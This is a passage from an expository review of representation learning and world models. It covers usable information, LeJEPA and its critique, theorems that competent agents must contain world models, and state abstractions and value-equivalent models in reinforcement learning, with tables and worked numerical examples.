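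The benefit depended on choosing the right state. On Shapes3D, a set of images of simple objects, all 15 encoders reached perfect accuracy on the source task. The researchers then tested them on 1,004 new rules unrelated to the preserved state. With few labels, the reuse score was 0.6410 for encoders trained only on the source task and 0.6040 for those that also preserved the state. The source-only encoders scored higher in all five training seeds, though the difference shrank to 0.0028 with full labels.

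Meng and colleagues also varied how many distinctions training required. CIFAR-100 groups its fine classes into broad classes of five. During training, an extra label split each broad class into one to five groups, and performance on the source task stayed matched across these groupings. The table gives accuracy on later tasks for two network designs.

| Groups within each broad class | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
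|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.308 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.326 |

Average accuracy rose at every step for both designs. With a single group, the extra label added nothing to the broad class, but the encoder still achieved most of the performance it reached with five groups.

### Information that is present but hard to use

A frozen encoder can fail on a new task because its output has lost a distinction the task needs, or because the new predictor cannot extract that distinction. Meng and colleagues isolated the second cause by applying reversible changes of coordinates to an encoder's output. They first applied the same change to every image, then varied the change between images without indicating which change each image had received.

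| Coordinate changes in use | Low-shot reuse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One, shared by all images | 0.4099 |
| Two | 0.3449 |
| Four | 0.2679 |
| Eight | 0.1836 |
| Varying image by image | 0.0154 |

A shared change did no harm because the new predictor learned to work in the new coordinates. Unmarked changes did increasing harm. When the researchers supplied each image's change and reversed it before prediction, reuse returned to 0.4096 in every condition.

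The scrambled vector and a record of the change together determine the original vector, so in that sense no information was lost. The scrambled vector alone may hold less information, just as the match answer alone gives no information about an object's colour to someone who doesn't know its shape. With long vectors, a powerful decoder might be able to infer the change from the scrambled vector, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

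A smaller example from the same paper shows that a linear classifier can fail even when no information about the answer is missing. In terms of the earlier objects, colour and shape are stored as two coordinates, each 0 or 1. These coordinates determine the match answer, but the matching objects sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Any linear classifier is therefore wrong about at least one of the four objects. Storing only the match answer would keep less information but allow a perfect linear classifier.

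Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Let 𝒱 be the class of decoders that someone is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about Y for that person is the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves:

H_𝒱(Y|T) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f(Y|T)].

The usable information is the improvement over the best forecast in 𝒱 that ignores T:

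I_𝒱(T→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|T).

If 𝒱 contains every possible decoder, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 is logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the coordinates through an S-shaped curve, the best forecast from colour and shape is 50% for all four objects. The summary then contains one bit of mutual information about the match but zero usable bits. Computing the match answer and storing it as a third coordinate raises the usable information to one bit. Processing a summary can therefore increase its usable information, whereas the data processing inequality rules out any such gain in mutual information.

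Under this definition, the reduction in log loss that a probe achieves estimates the usable information for that type of probe. But the definition assumes that someone can find the best decoder in the class. Meng and colleagues' low-shot results also depend on how many labelled examples it takes to find that decoder.

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) built a training method on this idea in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. The method keeps the two aims of the original bottleneck but measures both with the decoders in 𝒱. The encoder should make it as easy as possible for these decoders to predict the label, and as hard as possible for them to distinguish inputs with the same label. To enforce the second aim, one can assign arbitrary labels to the inputs within each class and penalise the encoder when decoders in 𝒱 can learn those labels.

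The penalty is meant to stop a later predictor from memorising accidental details of a small training set. Dubois and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, any predictor in 𝒱 that fits the training data as well as possible also does as well as possible on new data. This helps with predicting the named label, but the penalty also makes it difficult for decoders in 𝒱 to perform a new task that separates images within a class, even if a stronger decoder could still perform it.

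### Deleting a variable or moving it out of view

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) distinguishes representational compression, in which the encoder irreversibly discards irrelevant information, from readout compression, in which the encoder keeps that information in directions that a particular linear readout ignores. For instance, if an encoder stores colour in one coordinate and shape in another, and a readout uses only the first coordinate, its output does not depend on shape, even though the encoding still contains it.

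The two kinds of compression can work equally well for the original task, but only one keeps the information needed to answer a later question about shape, which then requires only a new readout. Probing for colour doesn't distinguish them, so Kalburge and Lengyel's functional information bottleneck method also trains a probe to reconstruct the inputs.

They developed it in response to an earlier claim about networks that combine noisy cues. Researchers had trained a network to estimate a quantity from two cues, frozen it, and connected it to a second network that received a third cue. The combined network performed optimally, which suggested that the frozen part had computed a probability distribution over the quantity. But a frozen part that just copied its two cues would have passed the same test.

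Kalburge and Lengyel trained small networks on cue combination and on estimating the sum of two quantities. They also trained recurrent networks to track a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. In each case the correct distribution was known, so they could check whether probes recovered it. On the two static tasks, probes recovered it well from the trained networks. They also recovered the raw inputs about as well as from a plain copy, so the networks had reformatted their inputs without discarding much. (There was an exception when the test conditions lay outside the training range. Some networks then compressed their inputs late in training but also lost track of how uncertain the estimate was.)

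The recurrent networks discarded some information, especially about older measurements, but far less than the optimal procedure does, which keeps only the current belief state. Reducing the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 did not produce a minimal summary either. The networks also did not reliably make irrelevant information inaccessible to a linear readout. On the sum task, nonlinear probes outperformed linear ones by about as much after training as before it.

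These networks therefore kept more information than their tasks required, which is useful to someone with a new question, but their training did not guarantee this. The networks were also very small, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

The opposite problem is to pick out the part of a broad summary that a known task needs. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove that fine-tuning with a penalty for using many variables can separate the relevant hidden variables from the irrelevant ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and observations that determine all the hidden variables, so it does not help if the encoder has already deleted relevant information.

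### Structure for an observer with limited computing time

Usable information still needs a named variable Y. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from a data set when nobody has named a task. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to possible data sets and run within a fixed time limit, and choose the one that minimises

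|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the best program, the length is the data's epiplexity and the second term is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure structure, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure what still looks random.

A string of fair coin flips has low epiplexity because a very short program describes it as well as any longer one. The sequence 010101… also has low epiplexity because a short program generates it exactly. Pseudorandom numbers show why the time limit matters. A generator can expand a 100-bit seed into a million bits, but the output's Shannon entropy is still at most 100 bits. If the generator is secure, no efficient program can distinguish the output from coin flips, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million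 bits and its epiplexity is close to that of real coin flips.

Computation can create structure for an observer with limited computing time. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer with unlimited time can predict the grid from the rules alone, but one with less time predicts better by also learning about gliders and other recurring patterns, which takes a longer program.

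Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A simple estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from three bits per token to one bit per token as the network trains on a million tokens, the area is a million bits. A more rigorous method adds up the divergence between a teacher network and a student that learns from the teacher's output.

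They report that epiplexity correlates with performance outside the training distribution and helps to explain why pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images. In their explanation, a network trained on highly structured data develops internal routines that it can reuse on other tasks. They add that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on a specific task. For example, a network may learn a great deal from a million chess games that does not help it identify birds. Meng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since no task-independent score could have ranked their encoders correctly for both the compatible and the unrelated tasks.

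### LeJEPA and features for unknown tasks

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, try to design an encoder for tasks that nobody has specified. Their method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture. The network receives several views of an image, such as different crops, and learns to predict the features (or embedding) of one view from those of another. A network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same features. Earlier methods used various training tricks to avoid this collapse, whereas LeJEPA prescribes how the features should be distributed.

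The prescribed distribution is an isotropic Gaussian, which is a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. For linear probes, the argument compares two encoders whose features carry the same information and have the same total variance. One spreads the variance evenly over all directions and the other does not. Suppose there are two features, with variances of 1 and 1 in the even case and 1.9 and 0.1 in the uneven case. Probes usually include a penalty on large coefficients, which shrinks a coefficient by the factor

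variance / (variance + penalty).

With a penalty of 0.1, both coefficients in the even case keep 91% of their correct size. In the uneven case, the coefficient on the high-variance feature keeps 95%, but the one on the low-variance feature keeps only 50%, so performance is much worse on a task that depends on the low-variance feature. A designer who knows nothing about the task can avoid that risk by spreading the variance evenly.

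Balestriero and LeCun add that, without a penalty, uneven features make the coefficients vary more between training sets. In the example, the total variance of the coefficients is about five times as large. This need not make predictions worse, because unpenalized least squares gives the same predictions however one stretches the features.

The linear argument requires an even spread but not a Gaussian shape. The case for a Gaussian shape comes from predictors that average the labels of nearby examples. Where the density of examples changes steeply, most neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average towards their labels. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the leading term of this bias when neighbourhoods are small. The isotropic Gaussian also minimises an upper bound on the bias of a related method that weights examples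 by distance. Both results assume some smoothness conditions.

LeJEPA's isotropic Gaussian condition constrains how features are distributed, not what information they contain, so an encoder could meet it by encoding irrelevant noise. What LeJEPA keeps about an image depends largely on the choice of views, as in other methods that train on altered copies. The Gaussian distribution then makes the information that is kept easy for a simple predictor to use when nobody knows in advance which part will matter.

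To enforce the distribution, LeJEPA projects a batch of features onto random directions and penalises any difference between each projection and a standard bell curve. If every direction matched exactly, the features would follow an isotropic Gaussian. One number sets the balance between this penalty and the prediction loss.

LeJEPA trained stably on about 50 network designs without the usual tricks. Its training loss predicted later accuracy with a rank correlation of about 0.85, so a designer can compare encoders without labels. On Galaxy10, a set of telescope images with 11,000 training examples, networks trained with LeJEPA on those images alone beat much larger-scale networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

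The table compares LeJEPA with I-JEPA, an earlier method from the same family, and STOP, a refinement of I-JEPA. All three encoders were trained on ImageNet without labels. The researchers then froze them and trained classifiers on all the labels of each new data set. The table shows five of the eight data sets included in the average.

| Encoder | Textures | Flowers | Cars | CIFAR-100 | Pets | Average of eight |
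|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, 304M parameters, 100 epochs | 78.3% | 91.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| I-JEPA, 632M parameters, 300 epochs | 73.3% | 86.5% | 54.5% | 86.4% | 92.1% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA with STOP, 632M parameters, 300 epochs | 73.9% | 88.1% | 61.3% | 87.8% | 92.9% | 80.7% |

LeJEPA did well for a smaller network trained for a third of the epochs, but with one labelled example per class its average was slightly below I-JEPA's. The ranking again depends on the task, as one would expect if the prescribed distribution protects against the worst case rather than improving every case.

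Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that real tasks are not adversarial and that uneven features can suit them better. In the two-feature example, a task that depends on the high-variance feature loses 5% of its coefficient with uneven features and 9% with even ones.

They also show that LeJEPA does not produce the distribution it aims for. They constructed batches of 256 feature vectors that used only 48 of 64 dimensions, and LeJEPA's test accepted all of them as isotropic, along with 90% of batches that used only 32 dimensions. Adding more random directions did not help, but larger batches did.

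The two parts of the training objective also conflict. The prediction loss for an image is roughly the squared length of its feature vector times the disagreement between the directions of its views. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must have a vector of length 1 and the other a vector of length 2. Assigning the longer vector to the image with less disagreement gives a total loss of 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, while the reverse gives 1.7. The prediction loss therefore favors shorter vectors for ambiguous images, whose views disagree more. The other part of the objective favors an isotropic Gaussian distribution, in which length and direction are independent, so the features cannot satisfy both parts at once.

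Das and Chaudhari tested whether making lengths and directions independent improves accuracy. They replaced LeJEPA's penalty with three separate ones for the lengths, the directions and their independence. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 78.9% with LeJEPA's penalty to 80.0% with all three. Dropping the independence penalty raised it to 81.0%, and their final method, PolarReg, reached 82.4%. On the full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 77.2% after 100 epochs, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA with the same type of network. Some older methods that rely on training tricks still score higher. With a smaller network and 400 epochs, iBOT reached 79.8% and PolarReg 76.7%.

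The length of PolarReg's feature vectors was useful for a question outside the training objective, although length would carry no information about direction if the features were exactly Gaussian. A linear probe on the features correctly classified 91.8% of the tenth of ImageNet test images with the longest vectors, compared with 76.7% of all test images. Short vectors also helped to identify galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans as unlike the training photographs. They did not reveal mild blur or changes in contrast, because training on altered views had made the encoder insensitive to both.

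## When competence at many goals requires a world model

LeJEPA is an attempt to build an encoder for tasks that nobody has specified. Other researchers start with an agent that already does well at many goals and ask what it must know to do so. According to several theorems, such an agent must have a world model, meaning internal structure that can be used to predict the consequences of actions.

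### The good regulator theorem

The idea goes back to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to a system. The system's state S and the regulator's action R determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds when it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, when it minimises the entropy H(Z).

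Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only between actions with the same outcome. Since this randomising doesn't change the outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator whose action is a function of the state a model of the system.

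This result is much weaker than their title implies. They concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is "unnecessarily complex", meaning that it randomises for no benefit. The function can also be trivial. If one action produces the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always takes it reduces the entropy to zero, but its behaviour contains no information about the state. The regulator in the proof can also respond directly to S, so it never has to infer the state from evidence or remember anything.

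### A memory for games not yet chosen

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives conditions under which an agent does need a model. Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility and has the agent collect its data before it learns what they are for:

1. The agent sees data X, which contain information about the system's state S.
2. It stores a memory T and loses access to X.
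3. It learns which game it will play. The game determines how good each action is in each state.
4. It chooses an action using only T and the game.

The game is the query, and the memory T is a summary made before the query is known. Wentworth assumes that the agent plays every game as well as the data X allow and that T contains no more information than the agent needs to do so. If the set of games is rich enough, T must be equivalent to the posterior p(S|X), the probability of each state S given the data.

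Suppose two data sets lead to the same posterior. In any game, a given action has the same expected utility after either one, so the same action is best. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy.) A memory that distinguished the two data sets would hold useless information, so the minimal memory stores the same thing for both.

A set of games is sufficiently rich if, for any two data sets that lead to different posteriors, at least one game has different best actions under those posteriors. An agent with the same memory after both data sets would act the same way in that game and play it badly in at least one case. The memory must therefore differ, so T distinguishes two data sets exactly when their posteriors differ. The argument resembles the one for the coarsest state sufficient for a task family, with the best action in each game as a task.

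Richness is a demanding condition because the goals must include some for which different probabilities call for different actions. Suppose the data put the probability that a machine will fail tomorrow at either 0.55 or 0.95. If the agent's only task is to guess the likelier outcome, it should guess "failure" in both cases and does not need to remember which probability it calculated. Now add a bet that costs 0.75 and pays 1 if the machine fails. The bet loses 0.20 on average if the probability is 0.55 and gains 0.20 if it is 0.95, so an agent that may face this bet has to remember which case it is in.

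The new bet still does not separate 0.80 from 0.95, since the agent should accept either way. With bets at prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the agent needs to remember only which of four ranges the probability is in, which takes at most two bits. To make the agent store the exact probability, the games must include a price between any two values it might have. If the machine can fail in two different ways, bets on whether it fails are not enough, whatever their prices, because the agent's best choice does not depend on which kind of failure is more likely.

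The conclusion also depends on the agent having a reason to keep its memory small. An agent that stored all of X could calculate what it needed for each game later and still play perfectly. Even a memory that encodes the posterior describes only which state the system is in, and need not contain information about how the agent's actions would change that state.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

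*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover this missing part from an agent's behaviour. The environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, can eventually get from any state to any other, and never randomises.

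Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then switching on the dishwasher in the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

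To find a transition probability, the researchers offer the agent a choice between two predictions about its future. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P. The agent succeeds if it takes action a now and the door opens at most k times in its next ten presses, or if it takes action b now and the door opens more than k times. Its first action reveals which option it is pursuing.

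As k increases, the first option becomes easier. If P = 0.3, the door opens at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%, so an optimal agent switches to the first option at k = 3. Someone who sees the switch there can infer that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses narrow the range. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment's transitions without access to the agent's internals.

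For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.3 and the failure rate is 10%, goals of depth 101 determine P to within 0.07. If the failure rate is 90%, goals of depth 901 give the same accuracy. So even an agent that performs badly at long goals must have accurate information about its environment, as long as it achieves at least a tenth of the best possible success rate on each one.

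The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is one in a thousand, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the allowed error is almost five times P, so an agent could meet the requirement while treating a rare accident as impossible.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler goals. In the door example, the agent chooses between the door opening on the next press and the door staying shut for several presses in a row. If P = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices are enough to place P between 0.28 and 0.32.

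Richens and colleagues tested a similar method on agents that had each learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in random environments with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200, and then stopped falling. For agents with 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155, presumably because their own estimates were poor. All these agents chose actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the method can extract an existing model but doesn't show that agents trained without one acquire it.

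Goals that concern only the next state reveal much less. If the goal is to open a door immediately, the agent only needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour on all such goals places no bound on any individual transition probability. If every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

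### Average performance and hidden states

A guarantee about the worst goal is hard to check, and many trained agents randomise. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance and allows random choices. The proof treats each goal as a bet with two sides. Suppose the better side wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. Each wrong pick lowers its chance of winning by 2m, so the share of the best achievable success that it loses, called its regret, is

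δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better side wins 90% of the time and the agent's regret is at most 5%, it can pick the worse side at most 5.6% of the time. If the better side wins only 55% of the time, an agent with the same regret limit can pick the worse side up to 27.5% of the time. An agent's choices are therefore informative even if they are partly random, except when the two sides are nearly equal.

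Nayebi applies this to the goals about counting successes, and estimates P from how often the agent chooses "more than k" across all values of k. With N attempts and an average regret of δ̄, one version of the bound limits the average error to

1.73/√N + 1.5 δ̄,

plus a term of order 1/N. The first term shrinks with more attempts but the second does not. An agent with an average regret of 2% could choose wrongly at about 2% of the thresholds, which would shift the estimate by about 0.02 however many thresholds there were. The bound of Richens and colleagues has no such floor, because they do not let the agent fail completely at any goal.

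The second extension covers environments where the agent cannot see the full state. Nayebi replaces transitions with tests, in which the agent bets on whether certain observations will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose an agent reads a sign and then walks to a junction that looks the same whatever the sign showed. Turning left leads to food with probability 90% after one sign and 10% after the other. If both signs are equally common and the agent has forgotten which one it read, its success rate when betting on whether a left turn leads to food is 44% below the best achievable, even if it randomises. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two histories. Control theorists already knew that a belief state is enough for optimal decisions, and this result shows when an agent needs at least some of the information in one.

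A bet on the likelier outcome reveals only which side of one half a probability is on. Nayebi proves that even perfect play on every such bet can leave the probabilities undetermined, for the same reason that guessing whether the machine will fail does not separate 0.55 from 0.95. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. A lottery with a 75% chance poses the same choice as a price of 0.75. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

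2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, this guarantee allows a typical error of 0.05. With an average regret of 2%, it allows about 0.21, so it is weak even for an agent most people would call competent.

These bets can concern a single step, so what matters is whether the best choice depends on the size of the probability, not how long the goal is. An agent can choose the better of two buttons without knowing how often either one works, but it needs to know how often a button works to choose between that button and a series of lotteries with known odds. Long goals can also require this knowledge, because the best choice can depend on how often something will happen over many attempts.

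### Questions that perfect competence leaves open

Even an agent that is optimal at all of these goals may be unable to answer a question about what would have happened under a different action. Suppose drugs A and B each have a 50% recovery rate. This could be because half of the patients recover whichever drug they take and the others never do, or because every patient responds to exactly one of the drugs. A patient who recovered with drug A would also have recovered with drug B in the first case, but not in the second.

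The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so the same choices are optimal and nobody can tell which world an optimal agent is in from its behaviour. Nayebi uses a mathematically equivalent example to prove that the recovered model does not, in general, determine counterfactuals. Answering counterfactual questions would require knowing how each patient's hidden traits affect the response to both drugs.

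Transition probabilities can also fail to show which of two events caused the other. If an alarm and a warning light come on in the same time step, the alarm may have triggered the light or the light the alarm. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan optimally for every goal without knowing which. But the difference matters if someone disconnects the light, because that would silence the alarm only if the light triggers it. An agent may therefore need more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the original one.

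### Whether the recovered object is a model

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean any approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. They prove that the agent's policy determines such an approximation, but acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table listing the right first action for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense.

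Cifuentes extends the theorem to random choices and hidden states, including a case that strengthens the objection. In this case, every state looks the same, so the agent never knows where it is, but the goals still refer to the hidden states and have no time limit. After the first choice, acting at random is optimal because random actions eventually reach every state. The transition probabilities can still be read from the agent's first choices, although it cannot navigate and may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, the agent would not need to know the hidden transitions. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

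*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different theorem, in which the model depends partly on an observer's interpretation. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the combined system stays within a set of good combinations forever. The observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. These beliefs update consistently, meaning that each new belief includes every environment state still possible given the old belief, the latest action and the latest sensor reading.

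Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24.

This theorem applies to every good regulator in a deterministic setting and does not require optimal behaviour or a rich set of goals. It applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single, unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. An agent can therefore have a model in their sense even if its state contains no information about its environment.

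### Goals outside the tested family

Richens and colleagues' method tests an agent only on goals about counting, but the probabilities it recovers can be used to plan for any goal defined over the same states. Someone who had tested an agent on enough goals involving the doors and buttons in a building could use the results to plan a route that the agent had never taken.

The agent itself may not be able to make the same extension. Its choices on the tested goals contain the necessary information, but it may have no way to combine that information into a new plan. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had a similar problem. They predicted positions accurately but did not apply Newton's law when fine-tuned on forces.

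Small errors can also build up over many steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole plan succeeds 37% of the time. A model that puts the probability of each step at 0.98 would predict 13%. An error too small to matter on the tested goals could therefore lead to the wrong choice between a long plan and a short one.

A more basic limit is that an agent can be competent at the tested goals without representing distinctions those goals never require. Suppose an office robot's only goals are to deliver parcels to specified rooms, and wall colour does not affect how it moves. It can be optimal at all these goals without registering colour, and may then be unable to find a room with red walls. A theorist could include wall colour in the state description and require competence at all goals over those states. But those goals would already include finding red walls, so the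 theorem would not have predicted success at a new kind of goal.

Nayebi states explicitly that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes a distinction its goals never test. Requiring only good average performance weakens the guarantee further. If 1% of the tests depend on wall colour, an agent can ignore colour and add at most one percentage point to its average regret.

An agent may still keep distinctions that its goals do not require, as the small networks of Kalburge and Lengyel did. Nayebi proves that if two agents have negligible regret on the same bets, and neither remembers more than those bets require, then their memories are equivalent up to relabelling. Without the limit on memory, two delivery robots with identical performance records could differ in whether they remember the colour of the walls.

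## Planning models built for one reward and used for another

Someone may build a delivery robot to be fast and later want it to avoid wet floors. Much of what the robot learned about the building could still be useful, but it didn't need to record wet floors to be fast.

In reinforcement learning, an agent also receives a numerical reward after each action. The rewards and the transition probabilities together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of an action under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below one. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The reward is the query here, and a designer may have to decide what information the agent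 keeps before knowing the reward.

### Which states an agent can merge

A state abstraction groups states and treats each group as a single state. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) defined five kinds in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, and Walsh, Li and Littman review them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table lists them from strictest to loosest. Each kind permits every merger permitted by the kind above it, and sometimes more. The third column refers to Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions from experience.

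| Merged states must agree on | Planning over groups is optimal | Q-learning over groups finds an optimal policy | Works for any new reward that is the same throughout each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the probability of moving to each group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy that treats merged states alike | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| The value of every action under an optimal policy | Yes | Yes | Not always |
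| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its value estimates may never settle | Not always |
| The best action | Not always | Not always | Not always |

Only the strictest kind of abstraction lets an agent predict which group of states comes next, and the agent can then attach any reward to the groups. Preserving values is not enough for this. Suppose one state offers a cheque for 1 and another offers a lottery ticket that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent can decline either offer and take 0.5 instead. Both offers have a value of 1, so an abstraction that preserves only values can merge the two states. If cheques later become worthless, the agent should decline the cheque but still accept the ticket, and after the merge it cannot tell which it has been offered.

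Walsh and colleagues show how much the choice of abstraction matters even for one reward. In their grid, the agent can change a colour variable, but incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. Changing it is never worthwhile, so colour affects the values of actions but not which action is best. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action keeps the colour and both coordinates. One that preserves the best action and its value keeps only the coordinates, and one that preserves only the best action keeps just the horizontal coordinate. Planning with this last abstraction gives a suboptimal policy, because the abstraction merges states with different values and so distorts the values of the actions that lead to them.

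They also propose that the designer choose an abstraction for future tasks by solving several sample tasks and keeping every variable that mattered in at least one of them. This method can still fail if there are few sample tasks or the new task is unusual.

### A red tile

A robot moves one tile at a time on a grid with two rows and three columns, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. Reaching the right-hand column gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. The top tile of the middle column is red, but the colour has no effect on the reward or on how the robot moves. The two tiles in each column are equally far from the goal, so even the strictest abstraction merges them. A robot that uses this abstraction can tell only which column it is in.

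Now suppose that entering the red tile gives a reward of −0.5. From the top-left tile, going straight right is worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, while going down first is worth 0.9² = 0.81. From the bottom-left tile, going straight right is worth 0.9. If the robot is equally likely to start in either tile, the best policy is worth 0.855 on average.

A robot that chooses its action from its column alone has to follow the same rule in both tiles. Always going right has an average value of 0.65, and the best random mixture of "right" and "down" has an average value of 0.69. More training cannot close the gap. This is consistent with the table, whose guarantee covers only rewards that are the same throughout each group.

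### Predicting rewards or maximising them

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compares abstractions that keep enough information to maximise the reward with abstractions that keep enough to predict it. In one example, an agent on a 3 × 3 grid gets a reward of 1 when it enters the right-hand column from the centre.

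In a grid of nine tiles in three columns, moving right is always a best action, so a reward-maximising abstraction can merge all the tiles into one group. Averaged over the tiles, moving right then appears to give a reward of 1/3 and the other actions none. This is enough to choose a best action but not to predict when the reward will arrive. A reward-predictive abstraction merges two states only if every sequence of actions gives the same expected rewards from both, so here it keeps three groups, one for each column.

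The researchers then moved the reward to another column and put a barrier in a different place. The agent now had to go left from some columns and right from others, which is impossible with a single group. The three column groups still worked, although the agent had to learn a new policy for them. In a later simulation, an agent that had learned one musical scale on a guitar reused its grouping of fretboard positions to learn other scales quickly.

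These transfers succeed because both tasks have the same underlying structure. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) points out that a reward-predictive representation still reflects the task that produced it. If the information it keeps is irrelevant to the next task, the agent has to go back to the original state and learn a new representation. The robot that must avoid the red tile has to do this, because a reward-predictive abstraction for its original reward also merges the two rows.

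### Models that only have to get values right

An agent can also plan with a model that predicts rewards and next states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model need not be accurate about everything. Many planning methods use it only to calculate

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(S′)],

where r is the next reward, S′ is the next state under policy π, and v gives a value for each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same result for every combination of the two. For example, a model could replace the lottery ticket with the cheque if the outcomes always have values of 0, 2 and 1. If the winning ticket's value rises to 4, the model will still predict 1, but the correct average is 2.

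Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model remains. For example, an environment with ten states and four actions has 360 free transition probabilities. With four policies that between them use every action in every state, requiring correct results for three independent functions leaves at most 280 dimensions of freedom, and requiring them for ten leaves none. The theorems about agents competent at many goals reach a conclusion similar to Grimm and colleagues' result, but from behaviour.

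A model that is correct for some functions is also correct for any weighted sum of them. An agent can therefore safely use the model to plan for a new reward if it knows that reward and the planning uses only such sums. For other functions, the model may be wrong by any amount.

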